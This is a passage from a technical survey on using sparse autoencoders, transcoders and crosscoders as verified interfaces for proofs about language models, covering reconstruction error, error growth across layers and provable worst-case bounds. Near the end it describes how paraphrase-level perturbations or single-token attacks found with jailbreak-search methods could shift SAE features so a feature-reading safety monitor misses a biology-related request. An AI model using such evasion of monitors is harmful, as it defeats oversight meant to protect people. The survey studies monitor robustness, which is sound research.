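Larger, newer suites haven't removed the problem. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, but inserting the reconstructions consistently raised the model's loss more at the residual stream. This is unfortunate for contracts, because the residual stream is the usual interface. The paper still lists as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much that matters in practice, and the search for truly nonlinear dark matter.

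FVU can also be a poor guide for comparing SAEs at the same site. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification. It used two measures of how badly the effects of individual features predict the effect of changing several at once. Across 1,800 results per task, the rank correlation between FVU and these measures was between −0.11 and 0.03. A score based on how well feature effects combine did better, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43. So an SAE with a lower FVU isn't necessarily a better source of variables for a contract that names several features.

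*ScopeSAE* (2026) provides the best evidence for treating the reconstruction residual e as unimportant. It found that e was mostly perpendicular to the gradient of the model's prediction, the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction lowered the loss. Adding back the part of e along the gradient lowered it by a further 0.11, so the SAE had lost a little useful information. Adding back the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33.

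However, the last number shows that the perpendicular part also affects the loss. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and e is large enough that a direction that looks harmless changes the loss three times as much as the useful one. An improvement in loss doesn't help a contract writer either, because the contract has to describe the original model. If the reconstruction makes better predictions than the real activations, a margin proved only for ĥ may fail for h.

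### Using the structure in a proof

If a matrix can predict part of e, a proof might treat only the remainder as unknown. The derivation here is an inference from Engels and colleagues' regressions, and no published proof appears to use it. Let L be the fitted matrix and r whatever it fails to predict, and ignore constant terms. Then

$$e = Lh + r \quad\text{and}\quad h = \hat h + e, \quad\text{so}\quad h = (I - L)^{-1}(\hat h + r),$$

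where I is the identity matrix. This holds exactly for any L for which the inverse exists, because r is defined as the leftover. A poor regression therefore can't make the proof unsound. The prover would need a bound on r for every input, which a good average fit doesn't supply.

The possible gain is moderate. If L explains half of the variance in e, r is typically 71% as long as e. Across the range of explained variance that Engels and colleagues found, r would be 53% to 92% as long.

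The inverse can cancel this gain. Suppose h typically has size 1 in some direction, the SAE misses half of h there, and the unpredictable remainder r typically has size 0.2. Then e typically has size 0.54, but solving for h divides r by 1 − 0.5, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.4. If the SAE instead misses 90% and r has size 0.1, then e has size 0.91, but solving for h divides r by 0.1. The uncertainty is then 1.0, which is worse than using e directly. If the SAE misses the direction completely, the inverse doesn't exist, because the reconstruction contains nothing from which to recover h.

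Predicting the length of e has the same problem. A contract could replace the fixed ε with an input-dependent limit, ‖e‖² ≤ a·h, which gives easy tokens a smaller ball than hard ones, but h includes e. Suppose the SAE never detects a feature that is either off or on at strength 2, and nothing else lies in that direction. The limit then becomes e² ≤ 2e, which allows any e from 0 to 2, so the proof still has to allow for the feature being fully on.

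Where the SAE misses a whole subspace, the contract can carry that subspace as extra variables:

$$h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + Us + e'.$$

The columns of U are the missed directions, s lists how far e extends along each of them, and e′ is the remainder. Module A would guarantee a range for each entry of s as well as for the features. The proof can then use the direction of this part of the error, which helps in the same way as naming a third feature did in the earlier example. Engels and colleagues suggest a similar change to the SAEs themselves, which is to add a few dense channels alongside the sparse code.

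*Shaped SAEs* (2026) offers some support for this idea. It divides each activation vector of Gemma 2 2B into a "live" and a "quiet" component and trains an SAE on the live one. Running the model on the live reconstruction alone recovered 89 to 94%, where 100% means no increase in loss. Most of the shortfall came from dropping the quiet component, because dropping it without using an SAE recovered only 92 to 95%. Adding the exact quiet component back to the live reconstruction raised recovery to 99% in every setting. A small set of unlabelled variables may therefore account for much of the damage, although an ordinary SAE in the same comparison recovered 97 to 99%.

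Unlike features, the extra variables are usually nonzero, so every contract at the interface needs a range for each of them. Any labels for them would also have to come from another source. A subspace of a few dozen directions might be manageable, but one of a thousand would bring back many of the problems of working with raw activations.

Another way to avoid the inverse is to predict the dense part from variables already in the proof. A skip transcoder does this for an MLP layer by adding a learned linear function of the layer's input to the sparse features. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved the trade-off between sparsity and FVU. Because the input is already a variable in the layer's precondition, the proof can track the linear term exactly without solving for anything. *ReSAE* (2026) similarly removes the linearly predictable part of the activations before training its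 SAEs, then rebuilds the original vectors through a chain of affine maps. On Pythia-1.4B, its reconstructions explained 78 to 86% of the variance, less than ordinary SAEs did, but they preserved the model's loss better when they replaced several layers at once.

None of these methods removes the nonlinear error, which sets a lower limit on ε even for a very large dictionary. Engels and colleagues found that this error falls when the SAE is allowed to use more features per token. A contract could therefore have a tighter error bound if it accounted for more active features, but it would be longer and harder to read.

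## Whether the error bound stays useful across layers

The guaranteed answer margins in the earlier examples all came from a single interface next to the output. If the interface sits several layers earlier, a proof also has to bound how much the error can grow before it reaches the output. Layers can amplify the error they receive, and they also add new error because a layer doesn't turn the reconstruction at its input exactly into the reconstruction at its output.

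### The recursion

Let h_l be the activation vector after layer l, ĥ_l the reconstruction at the same place, and f_l the function that layer l computes, so that h_l = f_l(h_{l−1}). The Lipschitz constant K_l is the largest factor by which f_l can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose a proof has already shown that h_{l−1} and ĥ_{l−1} are at most ε_{l−1} apart. Running the layer on ĥ_{l−1} gives a point in between to compare with, and the triangle inequality does the rest:

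$$\lVert h_l - \hat h_l\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(\hat h_{l-1})\rVert + \lVert f_l(\hat h_{l-1}) - \hat h_l\rVert \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

The number τ_l bounds the transition error, which is the distance between the new reconstruction and the layer's output on the old one. The error bound after layer l is therefore ε_l = K_l ε_{l−1} + τ_l.

The table starts with an error of 0.1 and adds 0.1 in every layer.

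| K | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 819 |

The contract in the four-dimensional example needed an error bound below 1.25. The bound exceeds this limit at the third layer with K = 2 and at the twelfth with K = 1. Keeping it under 1.25 for twelve layers at K = 2 would require the starting error and the error of each layer to be about 0.00015.

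K is unlikely to be small in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so f(h) = h + F(h), where F is the attention or MLP computation. If F stretches differences by at most κ, then K is at most 1 + κ. A proof that bounds h and F(h) separately cannot give a K below 1. The error shrinks only if F cancels part of it, and proving that requires analysing h and F(h) together. For an MLP layer, κ is at most the product of the largest stretch factors of its input and output matrices. Attention has no single K that works for all vectors, because it multiplies one part of its input by another. A proof must first limit the size of the activation vectors.

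The plateau that Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 small suggests that real layers may often shrink small errors. But K has to cover the worst direction at the worst input, so it can be well above 1 even in a network that shrinks most small errors.

### How multiplying worst cases overestimates the error

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Both have K = 2, so the recursion allows an error to grow fourfold, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. After twelve alternating layers, the recursion allows an error to grow by a factor of 4,096, while the true factor is 1.

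Real layers won't cancel so neatly. But the recursion assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is always the direction the next one stretches most, and this will seldom be true.

A prover can avoid this loss by computing one K for the two layers together. This makes the modules larger, with fewer interfaces between them. A contract for a block of four layers could have a much smaller K than four chained contracts. But a developer who retrains one layer then has to redo the proof for the whole block.

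#### Measurements on the max-of-four transformers

This looseness can quickly make a bound useless, as it did for the transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models.

Their cubic proof, whose operation count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. It uses only three of the four numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and takes the worst case over their order. Gross told Filan that this step only requires knowing that the model finds the answer by attending to a single token. The best subcubic proof needed about 2 million operations and guaranteed 70.2% accuracy.

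The subcubic proofs lose accuracy partly because they have to bound some noise without computing it exactly. The model's attention to each number depends on a score computed by multiplying four matrices. Most of the product is one simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. When Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices, the leftovers looked like random noise. The proof has to bound how far the product of these leftovers can shift one number's score relative to another's. For one model, they compared several ways of bounding that shift. The last column uses the score's rise from one number to the next, which is about 7 on the same scale.

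| Method | Bound on the shift | Pairs whose order the bound leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers and read off the largest shift | 1.85 | None |
| Multiply the leftovers and use the product's largest stretch factor | 10.7 | Neighbouring numbers |
| Use each leftover's largest stretch factor and multiply those | 43 | Numbers up to 6 apart |
| Use a cheaper upper limit on each stretch factor (the Frobenius norm) and multiply those | 2,732 | All pairs |

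The layer recursion multiplies the separate stretch factors through K. Here it overestimates the noise by a factor of 23, and the version that needs less computation does so by a factor of nearly 1,500. Gross and colleagues report that worst-case assumptions about each matrix separately led to a trivial bound on the model's performance.

A better method, which works row by row, gave a bound of 5.67 when the proof multiplied some of the matrices together first and 97 when it multiplied none. For the same model, a proof that multiplied some of the matrices guaranteed 64% accuracy, while a similar proof that kept all four separate guaranteed 29%.

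When random numbers of the same typical size replaced the four leftovers, the largest shift was about 1.31. A prover who assumed independent errors would therefore have come much closer to the true value than any of the easily computed bounds, but would have underestimated it by almost 30%.

This model had a single attention layer and no MLP, so the error compounded within one layer. Multiplying out the matrices is a reasonable remedy in that case, and Gross agreed with Filan that it wouldn't be especially compute-intensive even in a large model. The same remedy doesn't work across several layers with ReLU neurons between the matrices, because the result depends on which neurons are on. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such noise stays small.

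### One code for all the layers

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* applies the layer recursion to a language model. It carries out the plan that Gross and Agrawal sketched in 2025.

The recursion needs a reconstruction at every layer. Separate SAEs would need a rule that links their codes, but a crosscoder uses the same code u at every layer and changes only the decoder:

$$\hat h_l = W^{\,l}_{\text{dec}}\,u \quad\text{for every layer } l.$$

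Suppose u has only one active feature, at strength 3, with direction d at layer 5 and d′ at layer 6. Under its contract, layer 6 must map any vector within ε₅ of 3d to a vector within ε₆ of 3d′. The proof starts from the ε₀ measured at the first layer and applies the recursion.

At the last layer N, a simplified version of the proof treats the loss as the distance between h_N and the correct output y. The triangle inequality splits it again:

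$$\lVert h_N - y\rVert \le \varepsilon_N + \lVert W^{\,N}_{\text{dec}}\,u - y\rVert.$$

The prover can compute the second term directly from the stored code, so the whole difficulty lies in keeping ε_N small.

The shared code also has a drawback. A crosscoder code can hold information that the earlier layers' activations don't, and the recursion counts that as error. Suppose a feature has no direction at layer 5 and appears only at layer 6. Two codes that differ only in this feature decode to the same vector at layer 5, so layer 6 gives the same output for both. But their reconstructions at layer 6 differ, so for at least one of the codes the transition error is at least half the distance between those reconstructions. If the feature has a length-1 direction at layer 6 and is off in one code and at strength 3 in the other, at least one of the transition errors is 1.5 or more.

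### Splitting the transition error

To avoid running the layer on every data point's reconstruction, the proof uses the linear interaction assumption and approximates the layer by a sum of functions, one per feature. Let g_v(u_v) be the contribution to the layer's output that the prover attributes to feature v when its activation is u_v, and let d_v be the feature's direction after the layer. Then

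$$\lVert f_l(\hat h_{l-1}) - \hat h_l\rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\Big\lVert f_l(\hat h_{l-1}) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\rVert}_{\text{interaction error}} + \underbrace{\sum_v \lVert g_v(u_v) - u_v\,d_v\rVert}_{\text{single-feature errors}}.$$

Each single-feature error depends on one number, u_v, so the prover can tabulate the error once for each feature and look up the values for every data point, which shortens the proof. The interaction error measures how far the layer is from treating its input features separately.

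#### The interaction error in an MLP layer

For an MLP layer, the interaction error has an explicit bound. Feature v adds c_{kv} to the input of neuron k, where c_{kv} is u_v times the k-th entry of the input matrix applied to the feature's direction before the layer. The neuron's input is its bias b_k plus the sum of these contributions. The neuron's dominant feature, i(k), is the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. The proof keeps only the dominant feature of each neuron.

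ReLU never stretches a difference. If two inputs are both positive, their outputs are as far apart as they were. If both are negative, the outputs are equal, and if they have different signs, the outputs are closer together than the inputs. Hence

$$\Big|\,\text{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_v c_{kv}\Big) - \text{ReLU}\big(b_k + c_{k,i(k)}\big)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_{v\ne i(k)} c_{kv}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{v\ne i(k)} |c_{kv}|.$$

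The bias cancels because it appears in both inputs. If w_k is the column of the output matrix that neuron k writes to the residual stream, adding up the neurons gives

$$\text{interaction error} \;\le\; \sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert \sum_{v\ne i(k)} |c_{kv}|.$$

The residual stream also carries the layer's input past the MLP unchanged, but this part is linear and causes no interaction error.

A neuron with no bias and contributions of 3, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 has a true output of 3.1. The dominant feature alone gives 3, so the error is 0.1. The bound is 0.9 because it adds the absolute values of the small contributions, which nearly cancel when added with their signs. With about 20 active features and thousands of neurons, the gap between the bound and the error can become very large.

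*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* derives the same terms more crudely, from the bound ReLU(x) ≤ |x|, so the biases remain in its formula. It then measures how strongly feature j interacts with the dominant feature at neuron k by the single term ‖w_k‖·|c_{kj}|, divided by a constant for each layer to make layers comparable.

The paper also describes a way to keep several dominant features per neuron. The prover would compute the interactions between the m largest contributions with the Shapley–Taylor index, a method from game theory, and use absolute values only for the rest. With exact calculation, the amount of computation grows exponentially in m, so the method is practical only for a few features per neuron.

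### Measurements on a story-writing model

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and read the model's activations at 17 places before and after its attention and MLP layers.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total absolute contribution at a neuron. The proof keeps only that feature's contribution, so the remaining 70% went into the error. The paper then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss, equal to a constant λ times the average absolute contribution of the non-dominant features. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

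| Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Dropped part relative to kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | – | 2.3 |
| 60% | Almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% (λ = 1,000) | About 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% (λ = 2,000) | About 25% | 0.09 |

At a share of 80%, the penalty cut the relative size of the dropped part roughly ninefold, with a modest loss in reconstruction quality. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models from 14 million to about a billion parameters and in a larger TinyStories model.

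The penalised features also stayed about as easy to label. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then judged which tokens fitted the label. It recognised 88% of the tokens that activated the feature and correctly rejected 92% of those that did not, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

#### Keeping one feature per neuron

Even if the dominant feature makes up a large share of the contributions, it may not be enough on its own to preserve the model's performance. The paper tested this by removing all the other features at each neuron of the second MLP layer and measuring how much of the model's loss the remaining one recovered. A score of 0 means that the loss is as high as if the layer output zeros, and 1 means that it is as low as in the original model.

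With a penalty of λ = 200, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the recovery that the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. At λ = 200, removing only the dominant feature hurt eight times as much as removing the second largest, compared with three times as much without the penalty.

These are averages over 10,000 tokens, so they don't bound the error on any particular input. They also depend on how well the full reconstruction works. At λ = 1,000, the reconstruction loss was only about 20% higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction recovered half as much of the model's loss in that layer. A contract writer who chose λ by the reconstruction loss would therefore underestimate the damage.

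The more serious problem was that reconstruction got worse with depth. The full reconstruction recovered more than 0.9 on average in the first layer, but only 0.13 in the last of the four layers. The decline appeared in every crosscoder trained for the paper. The test inserts what the crosscoder decodes at that layer, so the measurement involves no Lipschitz constants or worst-case assumptions. A tighter proof can't fix the decline, because ε_l can never be smaller than the actual distance between the reconstruction and the activation vector. A larger crosscoder might, since 1,536 features is only twice the width of the residual stream.

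#### Where features have to interact

The penalty can't remove interactions that a network needs. The paper also tested the penalty on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. Earlier work had found that each neuron in this network combines at least a sine wave and a cosine wave, both of which carry information the network uses. The crosscoder's reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share went past 60%.

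For such neurons a proof would need at least two dominant features. The interaction measure can help find them because it scores each pair of features. In the story model, the strongest pairs included features for "loved" and "liked", and features for the comma after "One day" and the comma before "Then". Grouping the features by these scores gave 73 clusters. Given labels from one cluster, a language model correctly picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A contract writer could use the clusters to decide which features to bound together, although the clusters only identify features that feed into the same neurons, not what the neurons compute from them.

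### Where the crosscoder proof stops

The bounds are informative for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model. Gross had expected this, telling Filan it was almost certain unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had points, because the error bounds would loosen very quickly from layer to layer. He wanted to set error propagation aside, as a gap between the worst case and the random case that all networks share, and use the interaction terms to find out what a crosscoder leaves unexplained. This is a sensible aim for interpretability research, but it helps less with chaining contracts, which requires the propagated bound.

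The analysis of attention and layer normalisation is also unfinished. Layer normalisation rescales each activation vector before it enters a layer. The paper hasn't analysed this step in detail, but suggests using networks trained without it as one option.

There is more progress on attention. The score that a token gives to an earlier token, before the model turns scores into weights, is the product of a quantity from each token. It therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

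$$\text{score} = \sum_{v}\sum_{v'} u_v\,u'_{v'}\,M_{vv'} + \text{terms from the average activations}.$$

M_{vv′} depends only on the weights and the two features' directions, so a prover could compute it once for each pair, or about 2.4 million times for 1,536 features. In the example the paper plots, one pair was much stronger than any other, so a proof might need to track only a few pairs exactly. But the proof would also have to account for the step that turns attention scores into attention weights and for the information attention moves between tokens. The paper leaves that to future work.

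The MLP argument also has a gap. The proof requires g_v to depend only on the activation of feature v, because the prover can't tabulate it otherwise. But the measurements choose the dominant feature separately for each neuron and each input, and that choice depends on which other features are active, so g_v isn't a fixed function of u_v. The inequality for the interaction error still holds for each input, but the prover no longer saves computation. Finding the largest of 20 contributions takes about as much work as adding them up, and their sum (plus the bias) is the neuron's exact input. A prover who does this for every data point could instead run the layer on the reconstruction.

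The prover could instead fix one dominant feature per neuron for all inputs, but with 20 of 1,536 features active at a time, an average feature is off about 99% of the time. Whenever the chosen feature is off, the neuron's whole input apart from the bias counts as error. The paper suggests that the proof might use correlations between the features that dominate on different inputs, or cluster the input tokens. If a few thousand clusters each had a stable list of dominant features, the prover could do the heavy computation once per cluster, and the proof would grow with the number of clusters instead of the number of data points. The paper predicts that better bounds will require longer proofs in any case.

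## Whether the bound holds for every input

The layer recursion starts from an error bound at the first interface and adds a transition error at each layer. Both must be upper limits over every activation vector the contract allows. The largest reconstruction residual measured on samples is only a lower limit on the worst case, because another allowed vector may have a larger one. Sampling is enough for an average-case certificate but not for a worst-case contract.

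In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper limits of this kind for SAEs and transcoders of real language models. To their knowledge, these are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models.

### δ-equivalence

They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activation vectors if no entry of the reconstruction residual is ever larger than δ:

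$$\text{for all } h \in H:\quad \max_i\, |h_i - \hat h_i| \le \delta.$$

For a transcoder, the residual is the MLP layer's output minus the transcoder's output, instead of h − ĥ. The box version of the error term limits each entry of the residual to at most δ in absolute value, but the definition doesn't fix how small δ has to be. In the four-dimensional example, where w = (1, 1, 1, 1), a residual inside the box can lower the margin by up to 4δ, so the contract holds for δ below 0.625. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, a box with δ = 1 allows residuals of length up to 27.7.

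The set H comes from paraphrases of one sentence. In principle, one can avoid listing every combination of synonyms by forming the smallest convex region around the embeddings of each word's synonyms, then combining these regions over all the words. Ten words with five options each make nearly 10 million sentences but only ten regions, each built from five points. A proof would then propagate the combined set through the network to the layer of interest.

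Current verifiers can't prove that a bound holds for every input to a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore ran paraphrases through the model, recorded the activation vectors of one chosen word at each layer, and used the smallest box containing them all. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and the chosen word was the one with the most dictionary senses, which should be the hardest case for features.

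The test for a value of δ uses a network that feeds the same h into two branches and outputs their difference. One branch is the MLP layer (or, for an SAE, a plain copy of h), and the other is the transcoder or SAE. A verifier then tries to prove that every coordinate of the output stays between −δ and δ for all h in H. If it succeeds, the test is repeated with a smaller δ, and if it fails or runs out of time, with a larger one. The smallest δ that passes is a proved upper limit on the worst-case error. A gradient-based attack searches H for the vector with the largest error, which gives a lower limit. The true worst case lies between the two limits, and when they are far apart, either the attack is weak or the verifier's bounds are loose.

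### Bounding a ReLU layer

Suppose h is a single number between −1 and 3, and the SAE has one feature, which reconstructs it as ReLU(h). Bounding the copy of h and the reconstruction separately gives a poor bound, because it ignores that both are computed from the same h. The copy lies in [−1, 3] and the reconstruction in [0, 3], so with this method their difference could be anything from −4 to 3, and δ would be 4.

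The verifier keeps that connection by enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$0.75h \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; 0.75h + 0.75 \qquad \text{for } -1 \le h \le 3.$$

The residual h − ReLU(h) then lies between 0.25h − 0.75 and 0.25h. Over the whole interval, it stays between −1 and 0.75, so δ = 1. An attack would find h = −1, where the residual is exactly −1, so the largest error found by the attack would equal the proven bound.

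The error bound that the verifier proves can be larger than the true maximum error. Adding a second feature, ReLU(−h), with direction −1 makes the reconstruction perfect, because ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h. The verifier encloses the second feature between −0.25h and −0.25h + 0.75. The slacks in the two features' enclosures are always equal and cancel, but the verifier treats them as independent and adds them up, so it can only prove that ĥ is within 0.75 of h.

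A feature adds slack only if it is active at some points in the box and inactive at others. In GPT-2 small's layer 6 SAE, which has 24,576 features, an average of about 74 were active on the original sentence, but about 8,400 were active somewhere in the box.

The check is feasible even with a large dictionary. For a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every encoder output, and the encoder, the slopes and the decoder then combine into one 768-by-768 matrix. The median check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

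Other activation functions are harder to enclose. JumpReLU's jump forces the two bounding lines apart, and the thresholds in Gemma 2 2B's SAEs seem to rise with depth. For TopK, the verifier sorts features into always on, never on, or undecided, then uses the fact that only k can be on at once. Ladner and Althoff tried this on an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 features and k = 32. After full rephrasing, 131,037 features were undecided, yet the median proved δ at layer 1 was 1.9, and the attack reached an error of 0.19. So a proof can bound the error while establishing almost nothing about which features are on. That may be enough for a contract that only requires some code to exist, but not for one that refers to specific features.

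### How large the proved errors are

For GPT-2 small's layer 1 SAE, the proved δ was below 1, about as much as the paraphrases changed entries of the residual stream. In later layers δ rose, and the attack's lower limit rose with it, so looseness in the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase. The other models showed the same trend. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, as expected, since they approximate a computation instead of copying a vector.

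The increase in δ with depth does not necessarily conflict with Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's finding that late-layer reconstructions did the least damage in Llama-3-8B, because they measured the effect on the loss, whereas δ is an absolute distance. Activation vectors often grow with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream, so some of the increase in δ may reflect scale.

#### Training for verifiability

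Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the layer 6 SAE to make it easier to verify. One method expanded the training data with vectors found by an attack. Another, called set-based training, pushed a whole set through the SAE at each step and penalised the size of the resulting set of errors. Set-based training reduced the proved δ by about 90%. The average number of active features on the original sentences also fell from 74.4 to 13.9, although the training loss had no sparsity penalty.

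The paper also reports that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. This is the same result in other units, since a tenfold reduction along each of 768 axes shrinks the volume by a factor of 10⁷⁶⁸.

After set-based training, the median proved δ was still about 50, so it must have started near 500. The median paraphrase box had a half-width of only 0.69. Lee and Heimersheim's measurements imply that a whole activation vector at this layer has a typical centred length of about 58. The proof therefore allows an error in a single entry almost as large as the length of the whole vector, which makes the bound vacuous for most contracts.

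A second experiment used boxes of the same half-width for every sentence:

| Half-width of the box | Median proved δ, original SAE | Median proved δ, set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At a half-width of 0.01, the retrained SAE was worse, with a δ of 30. A box that small barely moves h, so most of that δ is probably error on the original sentence. According to the paper, clean reconstruction suffered "slightly", but the damage appears larger in the worst entry. Set-based training seems to reduce accuracy on the original sentence while slowing the increase in error around it.

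### Which features stay active

The features named in a contract must also behave predictably over the set. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features on the original sentence with the 20 strongest at the worst vector their attack could find. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An index of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 features, and 0.13 means about 5. The table gives averages over layers.

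| Model | Dictionary | One synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 small | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
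| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The main illustration is a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" had biological labels. The only change to the sentence was replacing a word with a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone". The attack then found a vector at which none of those four features was in the top eight, so a monitor that reads features might let the request through.

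However, the attack searched the box around the recorded activation vectors, not the space of possible sentences. The vector it found may not correspond to any sentence, and the version with "somebody" may well keep its biological features. All the results in the table have this limitation. They describe what a worst-case contract over such boxes has to allow, and probably overstate what a user could achieve by rewording a prompt.

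The proof also guarantees a minimum overlap. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. For example, a feature that never falls below 2 stays if only 15 others can ever reach 2. After retraining, this rule guaranteed only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. Top-20 overlap is a little odd as a measure for the retrained SAE, because only about 14 features are active on a typical sentence and the top 20 must therefore include some that are off. The overlap also depends on rank, so it falls if the 20th and 21st features swap places, even though the swap doesn't affect a contract that requires z₁ ≥ 3.

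Overlap means little without a bound on δ. Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE with huge biases could keep the same harmless features on for every input, and so have perfect overlap without describing anything.

### Whether the SAE or the model is fragile

If a paraphrase changes the model's own computation, a good SAE should change its code too. Ladner and Althoff think this explains much of the remaining instability. They attribute the retrained SAE's low guaranteed overlap to the model because GPT-2 small changed its most likely next token on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and the retrained SAE follows the model more closely than the original SAE did.

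That argument has gaps. Several next words are often about equally likely, so the top one can change when little has changed inside the model. The top word also stayed the same on the other 79%. A guaranteed overlap of 2 or 3 features may be low because the interval bounds are loose, in which case it isn't evidence of fragility anywhere.

The paper's table suggests that the choice of dictionary matters. On GPT-2 small, the transcoders kept far more of their top features than the SAEs did, but on Gemma 2 2B the SAEs kept more. Each comparison uses the same model, although the two kinds of dictionary take activations from different points in it.

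Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence against SAEs in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They attacked SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B by replacing one token of a prompt or adding one at the end, choosing the token with a search method originally developed to find jailbreaks. In one example, a single replacement doubled the share of top features that a sentence had in common with an unrelated sentence. In most settings the attacks changed the SAE's features substantially without notably affecting the model's activations.

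Each of these attacks is a real token sequence, unlike the vectors in the box experiments. Their weakness is the assumption that a one-token edit changes the meaning only slightly. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so features should change in response. But if the activations hardly change while the features change a lot, the encoder is the more likely cause.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compared two ways of training TopK SAEs. When a rare feature was active on a sentence, it was still active on a true paraphrase 69% of the time with ordinary training, and 75.5% of the time with a variant designed to keep the ranking of features stable. Training can therefore recover some of the lost stability, though it did not recover most of it in this case.

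Both the model and the SAE probably contribute, and each needs a different fix. If the problem is in the SAE, a contract writer can retrain it or use a different code for the same h. If the model's h changes a lot under a harmless paraphrase, the set H is large whichever dictionary is used, and module A can't guarantee a narrow condition on any variable.

### From separate layers to a chain

Each of these proofs covers a box built from activation vectors recorded at the layer being checked. Each box comes from paraphrases of one sentence, so a test set of 200 sentences gives 200 separate results per layer, and none of them covers a precondition such as "every prompt that asks for a capital city". The proof adds nothing for the paraphrases themselves, because the researchers had already run the model on them and could have computed the errors directly. The proof does cover every other point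 in the box, but that matters only if someone also proves that the previous module's outputs always stay inside the box.

Ladner and Althoff describe how this could work. A verifier would take the input box of one transformer block, compute a set containing all the block's outputs, and check that this set fits inside the next block's input box. If every check succeeds, and each block's SAE or transcoder has a small enough δ, the result covers the whole model. This applies Hoare's rule of composition, with the boxes as the middle conditions.

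The checks don't succeed yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the sampled boxes are about five times too small. The paper lists several remedies:

- Give the verifier more computing time, which often tightens the output set.
- Enlarge the next block's input box, at the risk of causing the same problem further on.
- Retrain some of the model's blocks to be more robust, which would also tighten the sets downstream.

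Enlarging the boxes could make the proved bound much looser. In the experiment with equal boxes, increasing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained SAE's median proved δ from about 95 to 18,102, a factor of about 190. Retraining the model might work better, but the contract would then apply to a different model, which may have lost some ability.

### What attention bounds would have to deliver

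The check between blocks involves attention, but δ-equivalence doesn't, because an SAE or transcoder processes one token's vector at a time. In each attention head, the softmax function turns scores, each a product of quantities from two tokens, into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, which are what they contribute. The box method also needs a set for every token that attention reads, not just for one chosen word.

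A verifier usually knows only an interval for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound that such intervals allow. The worst case puts every score at one end of its interval, and after sorting the K tokens by value there are only K + 1 candidates to check. For two tokens with values 0 and 1 and scores between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 0.12, which occurs when the first token scores 1 and the second −1.

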